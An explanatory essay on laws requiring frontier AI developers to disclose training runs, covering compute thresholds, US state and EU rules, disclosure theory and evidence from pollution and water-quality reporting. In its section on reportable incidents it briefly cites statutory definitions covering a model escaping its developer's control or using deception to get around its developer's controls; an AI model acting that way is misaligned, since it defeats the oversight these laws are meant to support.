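# Can mandatory disclosure of frontier AI training runs reduce AI risk?

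## What must AI developers report about their training runs, and to whom?

Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI training runs requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to give information about that work to the public or a government office. A pure disclosure duty does not restrict a company's conduct, so a company that reports an alarming test result has met its obligation, whatever it does next. Governments have long required similar disclosure about factory emissions, company accounts and drug trials.

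Mandatory disclosure is new in AI. Until 2023, developers decided what to publish about a new model, usually in a document called a system card or model card. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" and to be open about how they did it. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) started from that voluntary promise and asked what a company could usefully report before a run begins. The European Union and California now have binding duties, and New York and Illinois have enacted duties that start in January 2027. The California legislature explained why promises were not enough. Major developers already published safety frameworks, in which they describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent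 and sufficient", according to the statute as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Whether mandatory disclosure lowers the risk of serious harm depends first on what a company must report, who receives the report and how early.

### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model covered by these laws is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in text, images or other data piece by piece, measures the error in the model's prediction of each piece, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. A frontier run takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages change the weights further: in fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on selected examples, and in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks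 and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication. The total is like the distance a car has covered; a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

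C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations.

A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^23 FLOP. With the same data, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 10^25, and one with a trillion takes 10^26. All three numbers appear in current rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI guidelines gives 10^23 as the rough point at which a model that generates language or images counts as "general-purpose". The EU's heavier duties begin at 10^25, and the American states use 10^26. One can also estimate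 compute from the hardware. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, but runs at 40% of that in practice, does 4 × 10^14. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months to reach 10^26.

Lawmakers single out the largest runs because computing power is a usable proxy for capability. Researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it. A developer also knows how much computation a run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, but it can't test the model's capabilities that early. Only a handful of companies can pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level exempts almost everyone else.

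Training compute is only a proxy for risk, and the laws differ in how much they rely on it. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", but its developer may argue that it does not, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. California's law uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, with no way to exempt a model above it or add one below it. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update that definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

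California, New York and Illinois all count compute from the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the same developer. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does alone. The EU also adds up compute across stages. Under its rules, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

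### What a law can ask for

A law on training runs can require developers to report five kinds of information. The first is notice that a run exists, with details of who is conducting it, where, from when to when, and with how many FLOP. The second is how the developer carried out the run, including the data, the model's design and the security around the weights. The third is the results of tests on the model. The fourth is how the company uses the model internally, for instance to write its own software or do its research, often before customers have access. The fifth is anything that goes wrong.

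Information about a training run becomes available at different times. A developer decides to do the run, and settles most of its design, before training starts. Belfield lists what a company could report at that stage, including the expected dates and FLOP, the contents of the dataset (whether it includes biological sequences, for example), the expected level of capability, the location and ownership of the computing cluster, and the names of the teams that will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Belfield argues for asking for several of these together because officials can check them against one another. Given scaling laws, the duration, FLOP, dataset size and predicted capability should roughly fit together, and an official can ask about any mismatch.

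Most test results come later, though a developer can test unfinished versions during training. Internal use can also begin before training ends and last for months before release.

Companies have a fair objection to early public notice. A run's expected FLOP reveal much of its cost, and its end date hints at a release date, which competitors would like to know. Belfield proposes sending the sensitive details to a government and publishing less. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter arrangement, in which a confidential national register of frontier models would record training compute, data, architecture, security and test results. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly. The proposal was modelled on registers such as the EU's REACH system, under which manufacturers and importers register chemicals they handle in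 quantities above one tonne a year. The two proposals ask for much of the same information but at different times. If registration is due only before deployment, officials may never learn of a run that doesn't lead to a product.

### Executive Order 14110

The first American attempt to require such reports was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It drew on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intended to, had to report to the Department of Commerce on its training activities and plans, the physical and digital security around them, who held the weights, and the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the department wrote its own definition,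 the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The order covered the existence, method and test results of training runs, including runs that had not started. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter of covered activity under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions. The bureau's reasons were largely military. In a passage that Belfield quotes, it argued that the government could hardly rely on a model without knowing whether the model would withstand an attack, and so needed to know about developers' cybersecurity.

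The government did receive some information through a pilot survey of developers, which the bureau said it had run earlier in 2024, before proposing the rule. The Defense Production Act makes such answers confidential by default, so outsiders can't easily judge whether any official acted on them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, before the bureau had made the rule final. The federal duty to report planned runs ended with the order, and later state laws took a different approach.

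### The duties in force or enacted by December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of these state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus in these and similar bills, centred on writing and publishing safety frameworks.

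The three statutes share most of their definitions word for word. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

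Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The laws go somewhat beyond disclosure here, because a developer must also comply with its framework, though it largely decides what the framework commits it to. New York requires more detail than California. Illinois will not require a framework until January 2028, when it will also start requiring developers to hire an outside auditor.

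California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, either separately or as part of a system card. The report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither list includes the number of FLOP, the dates of the run or the training data, so a report can fully comply without any information about how the model was trained.

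Large developers must separately send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it. The statutes direct these summaries to state offices and exempt them from public records requests, although *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes them as part of the published transparency report. Some of the same information may become public once a model is released, because the transparency report summarises assessments under the developer's framework, which must cover internal use.

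The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception in tests designed to provoke it does not count. The first three require that someone has already been harmed, so a foreign intelligence service's theft of a frontier model's weights would not qualify if nobody was hurt. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, where the period can start at a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. All three states require notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is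 an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, which California does not. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact persons, but does not itself require information about training runs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has much the same requirements. Both acts also require the statement to contain all the information the agency requires, so an ambitious agency might try to add questions about runs.

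The EU's AI Act applies to models rather than companies, has no revenue test, and sets its threshold at a tenth of the American one. A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the notification must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, and the Commission must publish a list of such models while protecting trade secrets. Providers must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Of the four laws, only this one requires developers to document for an authority how they carried out a training run. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content.

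A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and the Commission accepts following it as one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter and Meta has declined, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Signatories give the AI Office a model report, with their risk assessment, around the time the model reaches the market. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category expressly includes theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and their final report must explain the root cause.

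The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Law and threshold | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, above 10^26 FLOP | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | Before or at release | Public, with redactions |
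| | Assessment of risk from internal use (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Confidential |
| | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Confidential; anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, above 10^26, from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model (large developers) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Before the activity; renewal every two years | List of filers is public |
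| | Release | Public | Before or at release | Public, with redactions |
| | Assessment of risk from internal use (large developers) | Same office | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Confidential |
| | Critical safety incident | Same office | 72 hours | Confidential; anonymised annual report from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, above 10^26, from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model (large developers) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Before the activity; annual renewal | List of filers is public |
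| | Release | Public | Before or at release | Public, with redactions |
| | Assessment of risk from internal use (large developers) | Same agency | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Confidential |
| | Critical safety incident | Same agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Confidential; anonymised annual report from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 | Model meets the threshold, or the provider knows it will | European Commission | Two weeks | Notice goes to the Commission, which must publish a list of models |
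| | Request for technical documentation | AI Office | On request | Not published |
| | Placing the model on the EU market | Public | When the model reaches the market | Public summary of training content |
| | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Not published |

California receives confidential filings through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public can also use the portal to report incidents.

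### Which duties reach a run under way

A hypothetical case shows the differences in timing. Suppose a large developer with offices in all three states and customers in Europe plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly from the start of March to the end of June 2027. It then uses the model internally until releasing it in October.

The EU learns of the run first. A company that has budgeted for 2 × 10^26 operations knows in advance that the model will pass 10^25, so the two-week notice period can start before training begins. Even if the company failed to foresee this, the notice would be due in the second half of March, because the run would cross the threshold on about its sixth day. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk also begin when the model meets the threshold, months before release.

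The developer must have a disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois before March. The statement covers the company, and starting a new run does not require the developer to renew it. Officials in both states would therefore know that the developer works on frontier models, but not that it had just started training its largest one. California would have the developer's published framework but no notice of the run.

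At the end of April the total passes 10^26. This date may matter because the state laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount, and the duties on incidents and internal use apply to frontier models. Read literally, these duties do not cover deception by a half-trained model in the first two months. A broader reading is possible because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. From May onwards, the company would have to report a qualifying incident even if training were still in progress. Apart from any assessment of internal use that the company makes during training, this is the only way the state laws apply to events in a particular run before it ends.

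From July to October, the quarterly summaries are the states' main source of information about this model. The states receive summaries rather than the full assessments, and only if the company has made an assessment. The company publishes its transparency report in October, on or before the day it releases the model.

Under the state laws, a company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never releases. The laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, and giving it to outside evaluators does not count. A developer could use a model internally for years without publishing a report on it, while sending the states confidential summaries. The EU covers more internal use. Under the Commission's interpretation, a model is on the market even if a company uses it only for internal processes, as long as those processes are essential to a product or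 service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

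## How could a report make anything safer?

A developer that meets all of these duties publishes some documents on its website and sends others to government offices. The documents lower risk only if somebody acts differently because of them. In the hypothetical run above, an official might read a quarterly summary in August and press the company for more tests. Or a manager might postpone the October release because the company would have to publish a bad result with it.

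### The action cycle

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to company accounts, and described how such policies work when they succeed, a process it calls an action cycle. A law makes an organisation publish information. People notice the information, understand it and use it to change a decision. The organisation notices the change, works out the reason, and alters its product or practices. In Los Angeles, for example, restaurants must display a hygiene grade in the window. A diner who sees a C may eat elsewhere, and an owner who notices the empty tables has a reason to clean the kitchen.

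The cycle can break at any step, so the three researchers distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. A policy has effects once users change their behaviour. It is effective only if the disclosing organisations then respond in a way that significantly advances the policy's aim. If a developer publishes a worrying result on biological weapons, loses some corporate customers, and responds by writing vaguer reports, the disclosure has had an effect without making anyone safer.

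Whether users respond depends largely on how well the information fits the way they already make decisions. It has to be worth their effort, arrive when and where they are choosing, and be easy to understand. The window grade meets all three conditions. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) adds that the disclosing organisation must also factor users' reactions into its own decisions, and that those reactions are ambiguous. A safety standard specifies what a firm must do, but a firm that loses a contract after a disclosure has to guess whether better safety, a lower price or better publicity would win it back.

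This cycle is probably weak for catastrophic risk from AI. Customers choose a model mainly for its abilities and price, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm don't choose a model at all. A hospital that switches to a more careful developer is no safer from a pandemic that someone starts with the help of the model it stopped using. If reports on training runs make people safer, they probably do so mostly in other ways.

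### Officials, courts and managers

Most directly, a government official could read the report and act on it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of national security experts who learn of a new cyber or biological capability and propose further tests. It says a government recipient needs the security to protect the information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially.

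California's law gives officials limited authority. Under the text in AGORA, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own safety framework. The statute doesn't let either office halt a training run or order a company to fix a model. An official who reads something alarming can still call the company or alert an agency with more power, but the outcome depends on what that company or agency does.

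Disclosure could also reduce risk through the courts, though more slowly. SB 53 does not let injured people sue under it, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. If a model contributed to a disaster, victims could sue for ordinary negligence and use the developer's published risk assessment as evidence of what the company knew. Developers that redact a published document must keep the full version for five years, so a court might be able to obtain that as well. The prospect of such a lawsuit could make a company more careful years before any trial, but it could also make the company reluctant to look for problems.

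A reporting duty can change how a company behaves even if no outsider reads the report. Someone has to gather the test results, write the summary and sign it, and a problem that only one team knew about may reach people who can delay a release. SB 53 encourages this by requiring large developers to give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel for raising serious dangers or violations. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Because it must also share the warnings and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the employee accuses, a director who has received a warning will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

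When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors. A duty that binds every large developer removes part of the advantage of cutting back. This argument is plausible, though it comes from Anthropic, which already published such material and so had less to change than some of its rivals. The argument also applies only to practices that the law makes compulsory, and developers still write their own frameworks.

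Kolt and colleagues also want developers to learn from each other's incidents and near misses. They propose sharing safety information only with companies that contribute it, which gives each company a reason to contribute. The state laws have no such exchange. California's anonymised annual summary may lack the technical detail that would help another laboratory avoid the same failure.

### Evidence for later laws

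The main argument for SB 53 is that it will help legislators write better laws. Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to putting that approach into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies check the companies' claims and learn what a stricter law should contain.

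People with inside knowledge of the policy wrote the guide. One of them, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The guide argues that even with the law, California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Critics reply that SB 53 sets no standard of adequate safety. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the law a good first step but points out that a company could lawfully publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. The law does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers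 in a model already on sale. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* adds that the law neither defines an adequate assessment nor bars the release of a model that fails one. The essay also cites the 2008 financial crash as a reason to doubt disclosure, but this argument is weaker because a policy can reduce a risk without preventing every disaster.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the critics describe how the law affects developers' conduct now, while the Carnegie paper mostly describes how it might affect later laws. The California Legislature conceded in the statute that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The argument that disclosure provides evidence for later laws therefore succeeds only if the evidence is good and legislators can use it in time.

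Timing is a serious difficulty. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January. A faster route needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. An ordinary bill prompted by the state's first incident summary in January 2027 would probably take effect in January 2028, and models change a great deal in a year. Governors can move sooner. On September 18, 2026, Newsom gave state agencies two months to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The Carnegie authors hope for this kind of next step, but news coverage of AI incidents could have prompted the order as easily as any filing.

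### The unravelling argument

Economists have a reason to doubt that governments need to force disclosure. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, every firm except possibly the worst will voluntarily reveal what it knows, because customers will treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have safety records that customers would score at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 if they could see them. If no developer discloses anything, customers assume the average, 60, for all five, so the best two gain by revealing their scores. Customers then assume 40, the average of the other three, so the developer with 60 gains by disclosing too. The average of the last two is 30, which gives the developer with 40 a reason to disclose. Four of the five have now disclosed without any law requiring it, and customers correctly conclude that the one still silent has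 the worst record.

The result depends on several assumptions, and small changes to them can break it. If disclosure hurts a developer as much as losing 15 points would, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets, the developer with 40 will no longer disclose to escape an average of 30, and the worst two will both stay silent. Customers must also be able to verify what firms tell them, or the developer with 20 will claim 100. They must know that the firm has the information, because a company that never ran a test can be silent without hiding anything. Finally, they must notice what is missing and infer that the firm stayed silent because the information is bad. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* stresses this last requirement.

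CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers another failure, in which the firm is unsure what its audience wants. This could easily happen in AI. A model's unusual skill at breaking into computer systems might attract a defence ministry but alarm a regulator, so a developer that doesn't know which will react more strongly may prefer not to disclose it.

Most of these assumptions fail to some degree for frontier AI, and the Legislature's complaint that some developers' voluntary reporting was inadequate suggests that unravelling had not gone very far. A legal duty to disclose works best where firms are silent because disclosure is costly or because customers don't notice that information is missing. Where customers can't verify firms' claims, a duty alone produces more claims they can't verify. If customers don't care about the risk, they will ignore a compulsory report as readily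 as a voluntary one.

Once a law requires disclosure, readers can still sometimes draw conclusions from what a company withholds. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they safely can, so a sceptical reader may assume the worst about a poorly justified one. The absence of an incident report is harder to interpret, because a company files nothing whether it has had no critical safety incident or is concealing one.

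### Three gaps between a duty and a result

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort the problems with disclosure laws into three gaps. They studied laws on disclosing training data, which usually aim to protect privacy and copyright, but the same gaps also apply to the disclosure of training runs.

The specification gap is the difference between the information needed to meet a law's goal and the information the law requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs to be able to search the training data for it. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to provide only a general description of the data, including whether they contain copyrighted material. SB 53 has the same gap if its goal is to let officials step in during a dangerous training run. Officials would need notice of the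 run and test results from unfinished versions of the model, and the law requires neither.

An enforcement gap exists when companies don't file what the law requires, or file something untrue, and nobody corrects them. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues compare it to American food labels. When regulators sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies later stopped random checks. SB 53 improves on AB 2013 by naming an enforcer, but ARI notes that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General depends on press reports, tips from staff and suspicion.

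Even full and accurate disclosure can fail to change what developers do, leaving an impact gap. Readers may not understand the filing, or may have no better company to switch to because all of them do the same thing. Developers may also change their paperwork without changing their practices. Shen and colleagues recommend writing for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain a complex disclosure to others. They also warn that disclosure is not the right tool for every goal.

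### Multiplying the steps

A made-up example shows how quickly these losses add up. Imagine that a training run has produced a dangerous model, and that the developer's own tests would reveal this to a competent reader. Give the run a 0.9 chance of falling under the law, and a covered run a 0.7 chance that the developer reports it fully. A competent person reads the report with a chance of 0.5, that reader has the power to act with a chance of 0.5, and the action comes in time with a chance of 0.6. None of these figures is an estimate of any real law. The chance that the report leads to timely action is then:

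0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.09

The chance that all five steps succeed is about 9%, although each step has at least an even chance. The chance falls most after the developer has filed, because coverage and full reporting together have a 63% chance and the three later steps together have only 15%. Extending the law to every run would raise the overall chance from about 9% to 10.5%, and perfect reporting would raise it to 13.5%. Raising the chance that readers have the power to act from 50% to 90% would bring it to about 17%.

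Multiplying these numbers is valid only if each is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Separate averages can mislead, because a developer may report 70% of its runs fully but be much less candid about the dangerous ones. If it fully reports only 30% of dangerous runs, the result falls to about 4%. Success at one step can also make others more likely, since a regulator with real power may find it easier to hire competent people to read the reports and to get full answers from companies.

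The calculation also assumes that a report can improve safety only if every step happens. But a manager might fix a problem while preparing the filing, before any outsider reads it. If that happened 10% of the time, independently of everything else, the combined chance would be about 18.5%, slightly more than the gain from giving readers more power. Even timely action may fail, because an official may order the wrong remedy, or the developer may fix the fault that the test exposed and miss a worse one.

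## Did making firms disclose pollution reduce it?

The figures in that calculation were hypothetical. The best real figures come from pollution laws, because economists have compared plants and rivers covered by disclosure rules with similar ones that weren't. In the more careful studies, pollution or breaches of pollution limits fell by anywhere from about 7% to more than 30%, though the researchers disagree about why. The US Toxics Release Inventory is the most famous case, but the evidence that it reduced pollution is weaker than its reputation suggests.

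### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that also made the chemical in West Virginia. People living near American chemical plants began asking what chemicals the plants held. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

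A manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees must file a report each year if it makes or uses more than a set amount of any listed chemical. The report states how much of the chemical the plant released to air, water and land, and how much it sent elsewhere as waste. The plant may estimate these quantities instead of measuring them. The inventory itself puts no limit on releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the filings in a database.

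Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases fell by about 40%, and the EPA attributed much of this to publicity. Some evidence supported this view. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined the first public release of the data, in June 1989. It used an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of some news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. If a share normally tracks the market and the market rises 1% while the share stays flat, the "abnormal return" is minus 1%. Companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns, so the figures were news to investors. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported higher releases.

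Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most after disclosure later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This suggests that disclosure reduced pollution, but companies with unusually bad figures in one year tend to have better figures in later years anyway.

Disclosure probably didn't cause the whole 40% fall. No comparable national record of toxic releases existed before the inventory, so nobody knows whether releases were already falling. Other rules also changed at the same time. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and an international treaty to protect the ozone layer was phasing out 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a degreasing solvent on the list. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* tests whether disclosure caused the fall at petroleum refineries,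 which were also subject to ordinary pollution limits throughout. Plants also estimate their own releases, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without lowering pollution, even if every plant reports honestly.

The inventory is also an awkward precedent for AI because it records routine releases but doesn't estimate the chance of another disaster like Bhopal. A later programme collected worst-case accident scenarios from chemical plants, but the government soon restricted public access to them.

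### Drinking water

A better test needs data from before the duty began and a group it didn't cover. Both exist for American drinking water. In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to make local water systems prepare annual reports for their customers, listing any violations of federal standards. The reports covered violations from 1998 onwards. Systems with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more had to mail it. Systems with at least 100,000 customers also had to post it online.

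Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared larger systems, which had to mail their reports to customers, with smaller ones that did not have to, and found that the requirement reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. The study's main weakness is that it covered only one state, with too few systems to separate the effect of mailing a report from that of publishing one.

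Fifteen years later the same two researchers and a colleague repeated the exercise for the whole country. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used records from 46,900 systems between 1990 and 2001. They matched each system above a size threshold with a similar one below it, and looked at violations of health standards. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with the duty:

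effect = (after − before, with the duty) − (after − before, without it)

Among systems that had to publish, the average number of violations per year fell by 0.023, while among the matched small systems it rose by 0.016. The difference of 0.039 is a reduction of about 33%, since systems that had to publish averaged 0.119 violations a year. Adjusting for system size and other factors barely changed the result. The effect lasted through all four years of data after the requirement began.

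The researchers found no reliable extra benefit from mailing or online posting. They also checked whether systems had reduced one danger by increasing another. A system worried about bad publicity could have added more chlorine, which kills microbes but creates less noticeable by-products that may cause cancer. Violations for those by-products did not rise, but they were already rare, and regulators did not yet limit some by-products of other disinfectants.

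The national result also has weaknesses. According to a government audit that Baker and colleagues cite, states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA. When Baker and colleagues excluded the 4,147 systems with 10,000 or more customers and controlled more flexibly for system size, they no longer detected an effect. Larger systems may account for much of the improvement, which makes it hard to say which form of disclosure worked.

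Customers couldn't have forced the improvement by switching suppliers, because nearly every water system is a local monopoly. The effect also didn't vary consistently with customers' income, race or politics, as it might have if pressure from angry voters had caused it. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that operators learned to run their systems better. But managers already knew about the violations, because their systems had been reporting them to regulators for years. What changed was that customers were told too. Embarrassment would therefore also fit the evidence, since it needn't depend on customers' income.

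### Fracking

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps fluid into deep rock to release oil or gas. A large volume of very salty wastewater comes back up, and some of it can spill into streams. Federal law exempts most fracking from the rules on injecting chemicals underground. From 2010, many states began requiring operators to disclose their name, the location of each new well, the dates of the work and the chemicals in the fluid.

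*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) tested whether water got cleaner after states adopted disclosure rules for fracking. It used 325,351 measurements of four salts typical of fracking wastewater. These came from 2,209 watersheds (areas whose streams drain to a common point) in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. The study compared watersheds with fracking to nearby watersheds without it. Because states adopted their rules in different years, a single national event could not easily explain the results.

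Salt concentrations fell by 14% relative to other watersheds in the same state, and by 9% relative to closer ones in the same river basin. Excluding low-lying comparison watersheds, which pollution from upstream wells might have reached, raised both estimates to nearly 17%. Bromide, one of the four salts, showed no clear change. Watersheds with only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover, showed no significant improvement, so a general clean-up of the oil industry probably doesn't explain the decline.

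The timing of the pollution is also good evidence that the disclosure rules reduced it. Salt levels near a new well usually jump between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when the most wastewater comes up, and this jump was 22% smaller after the rules. In four states with suitable records, spills and similar incidents became 5% to 6% less frequent. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but by the researchers' estimate more than 90% of the improvement came from cleaner operation of each well.

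The forms listed the chemicals going into the well, but most of the harm to streams came from the wastewater coming out, and operators didn't have to disclose what was in it. A change in the chemicals therefore can't explain much of the fall in salt. Bonetti and colleagues attribute the fall to public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers ran more articles on fracking and water, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water improved more in counties that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in states with shorter filing deadlines. Once their wells were on a public map, operators had reason to avoid any kind of spill.

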